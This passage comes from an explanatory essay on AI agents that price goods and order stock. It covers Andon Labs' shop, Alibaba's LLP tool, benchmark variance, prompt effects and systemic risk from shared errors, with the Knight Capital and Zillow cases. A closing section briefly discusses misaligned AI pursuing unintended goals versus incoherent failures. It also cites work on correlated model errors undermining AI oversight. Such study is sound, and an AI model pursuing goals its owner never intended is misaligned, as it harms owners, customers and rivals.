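The company also benefits from attention. *Andon Labs*, a profile by the company's investor Y Combinator, describes the business as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Strange orders make better stories than sensible ones, and the baristas put Mona's worst purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Press reports therefore probably make the agent's ordering look worse than it was overall.

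### A store without price tags

At Andon Market, Andon Labs' store in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The headline refers to the same kind of over-ordering as in Stockholm. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna expected to make one within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

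According to a summary by the Shop! Association, a retail trade group, a New York Times reporter who visited the store found $28 for a mug, $14 for a handful of pistachios and $10 for a bar of soap steep even for San Francisco. The store had not made a profit, though the reports include no sales or cost figures.

The shop's high prices and lack of profit don't prove that Luna is overpricing, because the founders made two decisions that also reduce profit. They left out price tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna what things cost, and some people will leave rather than do that. They also signed the lease, and rent lowers profit without changing the best price. If the shop in the running example paid $150 in rent per period, it would lose $13.10 even at its best price and more at any other price. To tell whether $28 is too much for the mug, Luna would have to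 try other prices and compare sales.

### Price suggestions for millions of sellers

A pricing tool on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, has a much narrower task than running a shop. When someone lists a used phone, the tool suggests a price, which the seller can accept, change or ignore. It doesn't haggle, order stock or need to remember earlier sales, so most of the shops' failures can't happen here. Its makers also tested it against a comparison group.

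According to *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025), the tool searches popular listings from the previous 90 days for the 50 products most similar to the new one. A small language model trained for this task compares the new product with them and writes a reason and a price. If the model is too unsure of the price, the tool makes no suggestion.

In a test on about 72,600 products, LLP came within 20% of the seller's own price 55% of the time. Without special training, the same small model did so 17% of the time from the product description alone and 49% of the time when it could see similar listings. Most of the gain therefore came from looking up comparable prices, which Claudius had failed to do before quoting prices for metal cubes.

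LLP also accounts for details that the marketplace's older software missed. The older software suggested $870 for an iPhone 16 whether its battery was at 95% health, at 70% or dead, while LLP suggested $840, $780 and $653, respectively.

Wang and colleagues then ran a ten-day experiment in which LLP and the older software each handled 20% of the marketplace's traffic.

| | Older software | LLP |
|---|---|---|
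| Sellers who accepted the suggestion unchanged | 6% | 17% |
| Suggestions within 20% of the seller's final price | 40% | 72% |

The second row may overstate LLP's performance. Sellers saw the suggestion before settling on a price, so some may have moved towards it, as the models did in the T-shirt experiment. LLP's figure was 55% in the earlier test, where sellers had set their prices without seeing its suggestions. Withholding uncertain suggestions may also explain part of the difference.

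Sales are a better test than agreement with sellers. The total value of goods sold rose by 0.7% with LLP, and the rate at which shoppers bought rose by 1.4%. The gains are small, but LLP now serves millions of sellers a day. If both groups had the same number of shoppers, the figures imply that the average sale was worth about 0.7% less with LLP. Sellers may have charged slightly lower prices, or cheaper products may have sold better. Neither figure shows whether sellers made more profit.

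Wang and colleagues also sorted LLP's failures in live use by hand:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective pricing | 40% | A seller in a hurry asks for less than the market price |
| Missing information | 20% | The description leaves out the brand or condition |
| Poor retrieval | 20% | The search finds no similar products, or their prices vary widely |
| Faulty reasoning | 20% | The model misreads the listings or makes something up |

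Only the last group is clearly the language model's fault. The first group may include good suggestions, because LLP's suggestion can count as a failure by this standard when a seller rejects a price that would have earned more. A stronger model would help little when a seller never mentions the brand, but the tool could include a prompt for it.

LLP's suggestions were above sellers' asking prices about as often as they were below them, with an imbalance of no more than 5% in any product category. This is good evidence against a consistent bias relative to asking prices, but LLP learned from those prices rather than from the ones that would have earned sellers the most. If inexperienced sellers tend to ask too much for used handbags, LLP would learn to do the same, and its errors would still look balanced.

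## What changes when the decision is repeated, reworded or given better tools

Anthropic changed several things about its office shop at once. Experiments that keep the task fixed and change one thing at a time show more clearly which changes help.

### The same task again

Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times in the simulated export market from the same random seed, so the differences between a model's runs came mostly from its own choices and their consequences. Final worth varied widely, with a standard deviation of $66,641 across Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and $18,816 across GPT-5.5's. Claude Opus 4.8 made an average profit of about $14,000 but lost money in six of its ten runs.

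To check whether the averages still rank the models reliably, they calculated an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same model. For an average of k runs,

ICC = B / (B + W/k)

where B is the variance between the models' true averages and W is the variance between runs of one model. The ICC was 0.626 for a single run, 0.893 for an average of five and 0.944 for an average of ten. Luck therefore accounts for about 37% of the variation in single-run scores, but less than 6% of the variation in ten-run averages.

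The figure is high partly because the 15 models differ so much. The same method gives an estimate of zero for the top three models alone, because their averages differ no more than expected by chance. Ten runs are enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank the strongest.

A high ICC also doesn't mean that an agent is consistent. Consistency matters to a firm because it gets only one run, not the average of ten that researchers can take. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average is nearly $20,000 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but if results follow a bell curve, a single Gemini run would beat a single Sol run only about 60% of the time. Sol never finished below its starting capital and Gemini did once, so a cautious owner might reasonably prefer Sol.

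In Bazaar, where agents bid for customers with hidden tastes, the rivals' behaviour also varied randomly between runs, but this probably explains little of the spread in results. Thompson sampling, the simple learning program that Ahmed and colleagues used for comparison, faced the same kind of variation and had a spread of $101, compared with $354 for Opus 4.6 at its highest effort and $612 for Grok 4.2.

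A single run was a better guide to a model's performance in Bazaar than in the export shop. Ahmed and colleagues sorted the models into four tiers by profit, and the tiers held in every run. This is probably because each run contains about 1,900 separate auctions, so good and bad luck can cancel out. In the export shop, an early purchase determines how much money is left for later ones, so small differences can grow.

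Repeating a task in one market doesn't show how an agent would do in another. Ahmed and colleagues also built a version of Bazaar in which specialist rivals had the advantage with two-thirds of the customers. Opus 4.6, which led the main ranking, earned $202 in that version, less than GPT-5.4 ($234) and Gemini 3.1 Pro ($297). Each figure is an average of only three runs.

Some variation comes from an unclear goal. In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues asked models to assign tasks to workers with two goals, company revenue and equal pay. Claude 4.1 Opus did well when it had only one of these goals. With both, it tended toward one extreme or the other, and every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (equality) to 1 (revenue). Claude 4.5 Opus chose near-perfect equality almost every time. An owner could probably prevent much of this variation by stating how much revenue to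 give up for equal pay.

### The same question in other words

If a shop always uses the same prompt, any effect of the prompt's wording becomes a systematic error. Suppose one wording raises an agent's price by 50 cents and an equally reasonable one lowers it by 50 cents. In the shop that sells 100 − 10p units at a cost of $2.60, using either wording alone keeps profit $2.50 per period below its maximum. The shop could detect the problem by comparing answers to both wordings, but not by repeating the same prompt ten times.

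Fish and colleagues tested whether the wording of a prompt changes how patient a model is. They had models choose between money sooner and more money later, and scored each by the annual interest rate that best fit its choices. For example, a model that values $100 now and $105 in a year equally scores 5%. They gave six recent models 36 versions of the prompt. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in scores, while differences between prompt versions explained 0.31%, no more than chance would produce.

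However, the versions differed only in a person's name in the prompt. The experiment shows that these models mostly ignored one irrelevant detail, which is much weaker than showing that wording doesn't matter. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers differed with the gender the name suggested. The models also differed widely in patience, which makes the share of the variation explained by the prompt look smaller.

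Other changes of wording have had large effects on prices. GPT-4 set different prices under two versions of an instruction to maximize profit, and the small model Qwen3-8B charged less, relative to the new scale, when every amount of money was multiplied by ten. Qwen3-8B's response is the clearer sign of error, because the change of scale gave it no reason to price differently. The instructions for GPT-4 contained advice that an agent can reasonably act on, such as a reminder that undercutting a rival sells more.

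Feng and colleagues found a similar difference when models decided how much stock to order. The models' orders stayed close to the best quantity when the task was repeated, but moved when the prompt described an attitude to risk. A smaller order is right if the owner wants to avoid unsold stock, but it needlessly reduces profit if the description wasn't meant to express a preference.

Removing unhelpful text from the prompt is one of the easiest corrections. In the earlier example, the agent that drifted towards a $10 price ceiling lost $2,772 over 100 periods. If the software enforced the ceiling, the prompt wouldn't need to mention it.

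### Telling the model to be rational

Adding helpful text to the prompt has been less successful. Bini and colleagues told 12 older models to think of themselves as "a rational investor who makes decisions using the 'expected utility' framework", which weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability. This instruction increased rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs.

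The instruction may work by making models calculate more often. With it, models were 11.4% more likely to describe their thinking as analytical, and analytical thinking was associated with about 40% more rational answers. Multiplying these figures gives 4.6%, roughly the whole effect on preference questions. But a model's description of its own thinking is weak evidence, and multiplying the figures assumes that analytical thinking caused the better answers.

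Longer instructions did no better. On three questions about gambles, Bini and colleagues told the models to list the possible outcomes, work out the value of each, weigh it by its probability and add up the results. This did not reduce the bias. In another prompt, they summarized the mistakes people typically make with such questions and told the models to avoid them. Rational answers fell by about 29%, and answers that matched people's mistakes rose by about 20%.

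Bini and colleagues blame information overload. The summary may instead have worked as an anchor, because it described the human answers in detail just before the model chose. Either way, an owner who writes "do not be swayed by round numbers" into a pricing prompt should check whether it helps. Newer models may follow such warnings better.

### More reasoning

Many current models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering. In Bazaar, raising this setting increased profit far more than the rational-investor sentence improved answers, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. The last column of the table shows the profit missed through underpricing divided by the approximate number of sales. The results for GPT-5.5's highest setting come from three runs, and the others come from ten.

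| Model and effort | Profit | Auctions won | Missed through lost sales | Missed through underpricing | Underpricing per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | $266 | 36.2% | $7,703 | $3,054 | $4.60 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | $821 | 61.7% | $3,440 | $4,973 | $4.40 |
| GPT-5.4, high | $1,936 | 76.0% | $1,570 | $5,058 | $3.60 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | $941 | 61.8% | $3,622 | $4,839 | $4.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high | $1,705 | 77.4% | $1,573 | $5,266 | $3.70 |
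| GPT-5.5, highest | $2,693 | 77.4% | $1,450 | $4,476 | $3.20 |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 won about twice as many sales and missed about a dollar less profit on each through underpricing. This suggests that reasoning improved its prices too, although the comparison is rough because the extra sales went to different customers. The total profit missed through underpricing rose by about $2,000, which supports Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that more effort turned GPT-5.4 from an agent that loses customers into one that undercharges them. But this total can rise even when prices improve, because an agent that wins more sales has more sales to underprice.

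GPT-5.5's results support the same conclusion. It won the same share of auctions at the highest reasoning effort as at high effort, but its profit per sale rose from $1.20 to $1.91. Reasoning may first help an agent find a product that customers want, and then a better price.

More effort did not help every model this much. Opus 4.6 earned $2,769 with extended reasoning off, $2,570 with a medium amount and $2,976 with the most. The largest gap between these settings, roughly $400, is about as large as the spread between runs at a single setting.

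The default settings also help explain why some newer models did worse than older ones. GPT-5.4 does no extended reasoning by default, GPT-5.5 does a medium amount, and Gemini 3.1 Pro always reasons. A firm that changes only the model name in its software may therefore change the amount of reasoning without noticing. At its default, GPT-5.5 earned about $600 less than GPT-5.3, but at its highest reasoning effort it earned about $1,150 more. Reasoning effort doesn't explain every decline, because Opus 4.7 at its highest setting still earned half as much as Opus 4.6.

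### Code and solvers

A model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, but it still has to write the correct calculation. *PricingLogic* (2025) compares two ways of quoting prices for tourist attractions. In one, the model reads the price rules and the customer's order and works out the total directly. In the other, it first writes a small program for each set of rules. For each order, it then picks out details such as the number of visitors and the ticket types, and runs the program on them.

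The owner can check such a program once instead of checking every quote. But if the program leaves out a discount, every customer entitled to it gets the wrong price. Code can turn an occasional slip into a systematic error, as happened with MiniMax M2.5's pricing program in the export shop.

Code can also miss the best order by searching the wrong range of quantities. In one test in *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems*, models wrote programs to find the best order for a seller of liquid, using at most 1,000 trial calculations. Some programs tried evenly spaced quantities, while Claude's moved step by step towards better results. The study attributes the differences in performance mainly to the search method and the range of quantities searched. In the earlier newsvendor example, where the best order was 225, a program that searched only up to 150 would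 return 150 and lose 11% of the possible profit, even with perfect arithmetic.

One solution is to leave the optimization to tested software. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) uses the term "hallucination tax" for the profit a firm loses when it asks a model directly what to order. It proposes that the model instead clarify the facts with the owner, such as whether customers wait or go elsewhere when a product runs out, and pass them to an optimizer. This removes errors in the calculation, but the order would still be wrong if the optimizer received a wrong fact.

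In *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026), the model proposes a type of ordering rule, such as "reorder when stock falls below a threshold, but never order more than a cap", and a solver finds the best threshold and cap from demand data. The model is then told how well the rule performed and proposes another. When the model had to choose the numbers as well, the results were substantially worse. The solver also helped the model find better types of rule, probably because a good type of rule can perform badly when its numbers are wrong.

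Better calculation may help less with pricing than with purchasing. Fish and colleagues found that o4-mini, an early reasoning model, came third of eight models in a purchasing task but sixth in pricing. They explain that the purchasing task involves more calculation, which reasoning models do well. In the pricing task, the agent has to discover how demand responds to price and changes over time.

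Software can estimate demand from past sales, but only if the agent has tried sufficiently different prices. Return to the agent that settled at $6.71 because it had the wrong slope for demand. Suppose sales now vary randomly by about 5 customers per period, and the agent spends ten periods on trials, half of them above $6.71 and half below. The typical error in the estimated slope is then

5 / (d × √10)

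where d is the distance of each trial price from $6.71. With trials 10 cents away, the typical error is about 16, which is useless when the true slope is 10. With trials a dollar away, it falls to about 1.6, which is good enough to bring the price within about 30 cents of the best one. But those wider trials cost about $100 in lost profit, and the shop would need more than 100 periods to earn that back. For a short run, the agent would do better to live with its small error.

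### Choosing a rule instead of a price

A model can also choose a complete pricing rule in advance and let ordinary software follow it. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) tested this in a market where two sellers take turns changing their prices over 50 periods. Prices are whole numbers from 2 to 10, costs are zero, and the cheaper seller makes the only sale in each period. A seller's rule consists of a starting price, a response to winning the last sale and a response to losing it.

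The sellers' profit depends heavily on their pricing rule. If both start at 10, keep their price after winning and match their rival after losing, the price stays at 10 and they share a total profit of 500. If they instead always undercut their rival by 1, the price reaches 2 in period 9 and they share 136.

Hillenbrand and colleagues gave this choice to three open models and compared them with people. Llama 3.3, the oldest model, chose rules that led to lower prices than the rules people chose. Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 often chose a high starting price and a matching rule, especially with reasoning switched on. GLM-5 with reasoning reached higher prices than any group of people in the study. When both sellers were reasoning models, the average price was 5.20, compared with 3.55 in a wider pool that included models without reasoning.

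In this market, reasoning made the models undercut rivals less, so the sellers earned more and customers paid more. An owner can also test a fixed rule against many possible rivals before using it. But the models could not change their rule until the 50 periods were over, so a bad rule kept losing money. The study did not also have the same models set prices one at a time, so it can't show whether choosing a rule produces better decisions.

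### Training on economic examples

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on games in which two players do better by cooperating than by both betraying each other, but each is tempted to betray. They made one version that maximizes its own payoff and a "moral" version whose choices also take into account what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Each version was trained on 400 worked examples, none of them about prices.

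Lu and colleagues then had two copies of each agent compete in the market where GPT-4 had been tested, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93. They used the same two instructions, a warning against undermining profitability and a reminder that lower prices sell more.

| Agent | Average price, first instruction | Average price, second instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
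| GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 | $0.31 |
| Self-interested version | $1.73 | $1.48 | $0.25 |
| Moral version | $1.64 | $1.44 | $0.20 |

Fine-tuning reduced the effect of the wording by about a fifth for the self-interested version and a third for the moral one. These differences are uncertain because there were only three runs per combination. But the training did change prices, even though it used an abstract game.

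The trained agents were less profitable than the original GPT-4o. At the average prices under the first instruction, each GPT-4o seller would earn about $33 per period, compared with $31 for each self-interested seller and $29 for each moral one. The self-interested agents set prices closer to the level that theory predicts for a single round, so they gave up some of the profit that sellers gain by avoiding competition. This benefited customers but left the agents' owners worse off than with the original model.

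Training also introduced a new error. When the self-interested agent moved first in the original game, it always cooperated, even when its beliefs implied that it should not. In one version, its stated expectations implied an average payoff of 27.5 for cooperating and about 50 for betraying. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training examples caused this, because they had deliberately included many where cooperating first was the best move.

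The choice of reward can cause a similar problem in pricing. *AIGP* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents price short-sightedly because they lack knowledge of the platform and haven't learned from experts or from long-run results. It proposes training a pricing model on an estimate of long-run business value. Training on immediate profit could teach an agent never to experiment, because it would penalize the $8 trial in the earlier example, which lost $27 immediately but revealed a better price for every later period.

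Training may also be unnecessary if the agent only lacks information. Showing similar listings to the pricing tool on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu improved its accuracy much more than fine-tuning did.

### What the improvements cost

Using a more capable model or more reasoning can add more to costs than to earnings. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a run of Bazaar costs $186 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $890 with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 earned $362 more in the simulation but cost $704 more to run. If the simulated dollars were real, Gemini would leave the shop's owner better off, unless the shop were about twice as large. The cheapest model, GPT-5.3, cost $26 and earned $1,536, while Opus 4.5 cost $1,295 and earned $1,677.

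More than 90% of this money typically paid for the text that models read, mainly the growing history of earlier rounds, rather than for reasoning. A shorter summary of those rounds would save money, but it could change the agent's prices, as it did when Gemini 3 Flash competed against a copy of itself.

The best correction depends on which error loses the most money. Suppose the shop's agent still estimates that each extra dollar drives away 8 customers, when the true number is 10, and its prices also vary around $7.55 with a standard deviation of 50 cents. It loses an average of $18.13 per period, $15.63 from the wrong slope and $2.50 from the variation. Averaging ten suggested prices saves $2.25 but requires ten times as many calls to the model. Using a program to calculate the price from the agent's demand estimate saves $2.50 and needs no extra calls. Neither method corrects the slope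 error, which causes 86% of the loss. The agent can learn the true slope only by trying other prices.

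## Can pricing errors be dangerous without bad goals?

Fears about powerful AI usually involve an agent that pursues a goal its owner never intended. The pricing agents in the experiments above mostly had the right goal and lost money anyway, which may look like a problem only for the firms that use them. The argument that such agents could still be dangerous has five premises:

1. Much of the loss from a wrong price falls on people other than the seller, or is permanent.
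2. Agents' errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out over many decisions.
3. Many firms use the same few models, so they share the same errors.
4. Agents act faster than people check them.
5. Markets don't correct the errors in time.

How many of the five premises have to hold depends on the kind of harm. A private loss, which the agent's own firm bears, can happen even if all five are false. Harm to third parties, such as customers and rivals, requires only that some of the loss falls on them. Systemic harm, which spreads through a whole market, requires most of the premises.

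### Who pays for a price of $7

The shop in the running example sells 100 − 10p units at price p, pays $2.60 for each, and earns the most at $6.30. If its agent charges $7, the number of customers falls from 37 to 30. The 30 who still buy pay 70 cents more each, which adds $21.00. The shop loses the $3.70 margin it would have earned on each of the other seven, or $25.90 in total. It is therefore only $4.90 worse off.

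Customers lose much more. Their surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. At price p it is the area of a triangle:

½ × (10 − p) × (100 − 10p) = 5(10 − p)²

This comes to $68.45 at $6.30 and $45.00 at $7, so the error costs customers $23.45, nearly five times what the seller loses. The shop could refund 70 cents to everyone who bought, but it probably can't find the seven people who left without buying.

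| Price | Seller's loss | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| $5.60 | $4.90 | gain $28.35 |
| $6.40 | $0.10 | lose $3.65 |
| $7.00 | $4.90 | lose $23.45 |
| $7.55 | $15.63 | lose $38.44 |

If the price is d dollars too high, the seller loses 10d² and customers lose 37d − 5d². When d is small, d² is much smaller still, so the seller loses almost nothing while customers lose about $37 for each dollar of error. With an error of 10 cents, customers lose about 37 times as much as the seller.

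The seller would also have trouble noticing the error. Suppose sales vary randomly by about 5 customers per period. A shop that simply compared its profits at $6.30 and $7 would need about 140 periods at each price to clearly distinguish the $4.90 difference from random variation.

In 1985, Akerlof and Yellen based a business cycle model on the same asymmetry. Some firms in the model are slow to change prices and wages after a shock, such as a change in the money supply. Each slow firm's loss depends on the square of the shock, but the effect on the economy is proportional to the shock itself. Behavior that is almost rational for each firm can therefore cause significant changes in business activity. The firms err through inertia rather than bad estimates, so the model supports the mechanism but doesn't show that pricing agents would trigger it.

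Pricing errors can also help customers when agents charge too little. At a price of $5.60, customers gain $28.35 and the seller again loses $4.90. The leading agents in Bazaar, and probably those in the simulated export shop, mostly charged too little. If real agents behave the same way, customers are currently gaining from many of their mistakes.

An agent's pricing error can hurt a rival more than the firm that made it. In the two-firm market that Rawat simulates, each firm earns 18 at the competitive price of 4. If one firm's agent mistakenly charges 3, that firm earns 16 and its rival earns 15. The rival can recover only about 0.1 by lowering its own price to 3.75.

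### One error in a thousand shops

Several of the errors described earlier were clearly systematic. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price in every run, and models that set reserve prices too low did so almost identically each time. Most of that evidence comes from old models. Some systematic errors, such as rounding and the newsvendor error, don't push every price or order in the same direction.

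Whether shops share an error matters a great deal to customers. Suppose 1,000 shops like the one in the example each miss the best price by exactly $1. If each shop is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the average price will typically be off by only 1/√1,000 dollars, or about 3 cents. If all the shops use an agent that adds $1, the average will be $1 too high, however many shops there are.

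| Errors in 1,000 shops | Sellers, per period | Customers, per period |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, up or down $1 | lose $10,000 | gain about $5,000 |
| All $1 too high | lose $10,000 | lose $32,000 |
| All $1 too low | lose $10,000 | gain $42,000 |

Customers gain slightly from independent errors because more of them buy at the low prices than at the high ones. Sellers lose the same amount in every row, so they have no financial reason to care whether their errors are shared. If nobody knows in advance whether a shared error will raise or lower prices, its expected effect on customers is the same as that of independent errors, but the actual outcome is fairly predictable only when errors are independent.

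Choosing the model that everyone else uses may even be in a firm's own interest. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared decision rule can look best to each user and still make society worse off, because everyone fails together. In the running example, suppose human managers miss the best price by about $1.20 in either direction, while a model is always $1 too high. Each shop that switches to the model saves $4.40 per period, but its customers go from gaining $7.20 on average to losing $32.

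Partial sharing is enough to stop errors from averaging out. If each shop's error typically has size σ and any two shops' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average across n shops is typically off by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each shop's price is typically off by $1 and the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the average across 1,000 shops is typically off by 32 cents, ten times as much as if the errors were independent. Adding more shops barely reduces this error.

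Using models from different companies may not help much either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 130 models, comparing only those from different developers, and also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

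*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts, which are closer to what a pricing agent has to produce. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But a high correlation would be normal even for excellent forecasters. If two of them both correctly give an event a 70% chance, their errors will be identical whether or not it happens.

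*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement you would expect from independent models, and there is no neutral way to decide that. For example, two unrelated models will agree more than a simple formula predicts if some questions are easy for everyone and others hard for everyone. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others and might attract any test taker.

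The same problem affects their simulation of hiring. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Random ranking is an odd standard, though, because if all the firms judged applicants perfectly, they would interview the same people and 75% of applicants would get no interviews.

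People also share systematic errors, as they did in the newsvendor experiments. A stronger worry is that models vary less than people do. Feng and colleagues found this in their own newsvendor task, although the models ordered well there, so their similarity was helpful. If a thousand shops replace their managers with the same model, they lose the differences between managers. Whether customers suffer depends on the direction and size of the model's error.

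None of these studies measured pricing errors, or how many competing firms use the same model to set prices. Firms also give their agents different instructions, data and software, all of which changed prices in the experiments above. Shared pricing errors are plausible, but they are the argument's least well-supported premise.

### Three failures without a language model

Simple software with no hostile goal and no language model has already caused large economic errors. In 2011, a member of biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million each. Eisen worked out why by checking the prices every day, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

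Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. A few hours later, the other seller set its price at 1.270589 times the new price. Each cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The prices rose nearly 27% a day, doubling about every three days. At that rate, a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million in about 52 days.

Each rule makes sense on its own. The first seller wanted to slightly undercut its competitor. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if it got an order, so it needed a higher price. Neither seller capped its price.

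The first seller finally cut its price to $106.23 on April 19, apparently without changing the pricing rules. By April 23 the price was back up to $237.19, according to *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011).

The book is a good example of unsupervised automation but not of harm, because nobody is likely to have paid millions of dollars for it. A language model might also avoid this mistake. When a user challenged the models in the T-shirt experiment with a price of $1,000, neither adopted it. Their errors were more plausible, and therefore harder to catch with a simple price limit.

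Prices in this case changed only once a day, so people had plenty of time to check them, but the sellers had too many listings to watch. One seller had about 125,000 customer ratings from the previous year, and the other had more than 8,000. An owner may be unable to check an agent's decisions because there are too many of them, as well as because the agent makes them too quickly.

A software error at Knight Capital, a US stock broker, caused large losses because the software traded so quickly. The error affected how much the software traded rather than what prices it set. On August 1, 2012, it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, traces the error to a technician who failed to copy a new program to one of eight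 servers, which caused an old function on that server to start running again. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and never retested the function, so it kept sending orders after the customer orders had been filled.

The error also affected traders outside Knight. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Some traders paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, while others benefited. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to systemic harm, though it lasted less than an hour.

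Spending limits are the natural safeguard against this kind of accident, and a working limit probably would have prevented most of Knight's loss. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop the software. Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not set these emails up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million, partly for these missing controls.

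A spending limit would not stop a shop from charging $7, because the shop spends less at that price than at the best price, needing only 30 units instead of 37. Spending limits protect an agent's owner from large losses more than they protect customers from small, repeated ones. A price limit could help customers, but whoever sets the limit has to know roughly what the right price is.

The property website Zillow lost money more slowly. Its Zillow Offers business used automated valuations to buy homes quickly and resell them. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow (2021) then wrote down its inventory of homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for every home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the next quarter. The company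 closed the business and planned to cut a quarter of its staff. Full Stack Economics puts the total loss at $881 million.

Zillow could have lost money even if its valuations were right on average. Suppose a formula values half of all homes $20,000 too high and the other half $20,000 too low. Owners who know what their homes are worth will accept only the high offers, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. Economists call this adverse selection, and it means that an agent's errors can cause a steady loss without being systematic. Something similar happened to the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, since customers could keep asking until they got a discount.

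Good results on past data didn't protect Zillow from this. GeekWire's *How homeowners defeated Zillow’s AI, ultimately leading to Zillow Offers’ demise* reports that Zillow's public price estimates were about 96% accurate on average, and closer to 99% for homes already listed for sale. But an owner may know about a strong smell that the formula doesn't account for.

A fast-moving market made the problem worse, according to *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020; the 2022 revision covers Zillow's exit). People accept a lower price from a company like Zillow mainly because it buys quickly. In 2021, ordinary sales became quick too, so the owners who still chose the company were more often those whose homes it overvalued. In the paper's simulation of such a market, most owners of good homes refused the company's offers, and about 80% of the homes it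 rated as good and bought were actually low quality. Buchak and colleagues don't claim to know why Zillow kept expanding. Its chief executive blamed the unpredictability of house prices.

Zillow's losses fell mostly on its shareholders, who lost money, and its employees, who lost their jobs. Homeowners it overpaid came out ahead. Other companies with the same business model did not fully share Zillow's errors, since they appear to have bought fewer homes in late 2021. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports a Bank of America analysis of more than 300 of Zillow's homes, which found that the overpayment varied by place.

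### When losing money doesn't correct the error

Zillow also illustrates the claim that markets correct bad pricing, since it lost a lot of money, noticed, and stopped. If losses stopped every faulty agent this way, pricing errors would be expensive for a few firms but would rarely do lasting harm to anyone else.

This works less well when the loss is small. At $7, the shop in the running example still earns $132.00 per period before rent, or 96.4% of the maximum. It can stay in business indefinitely if its rent is no higher than that. A competitor with better prices might eventually take its customers, but a shop with no nearby rivals faces little pressure.

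A pricing error may cause no loss when rivals make the same mistake. In Rawat's market, a firm that charges 5 while its rival charges 4 earns 16 instead of 18, so it has a reason to look for the problem. If both firms charge 5, they earn 20 each, and customers pay the higher price. An owner who looked only at profit would conclude that the agent was doing well.

The market still provides some correction. If one of the two firms discovers that its best price is 4.25 while the other charges 5, its profit rises to 21.13. The other firm then has a reason to cut its price too, and both may eventually return to 4. But the first gain is only 5.6%, and the firm has to experiment with lower prices to find it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, apparently didn't do so when it competed against a copy of itself.

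Whether markets correct errors in time therefore depends on the kind of error. An agent that buys thousands of overvalued homes loses money quickly, while one that charges 70 cents too much loses money slowly and may even profit if its rivals do the same.

### Accidents and wrong goals

Researchers disagree about whether failures like these or failures from bad goals will matter more as AI improves. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that a misaligned AI might consistently pursue the wrong goal or might behave too inconsistently to pursue any goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues associate a wrong goal with bias and incoherence with variance, the two parts of error. They found that variance made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, so they expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the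 steady pursuit of a bad goal.

One of their experiments resembles a shop's search for the best price. They trained models of different sizes to copy a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve, the same shape as the shop's lost profit. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. A pricing agent that improved this way would soon charge about $6.30 on average, but would take longer to charge it consistently.

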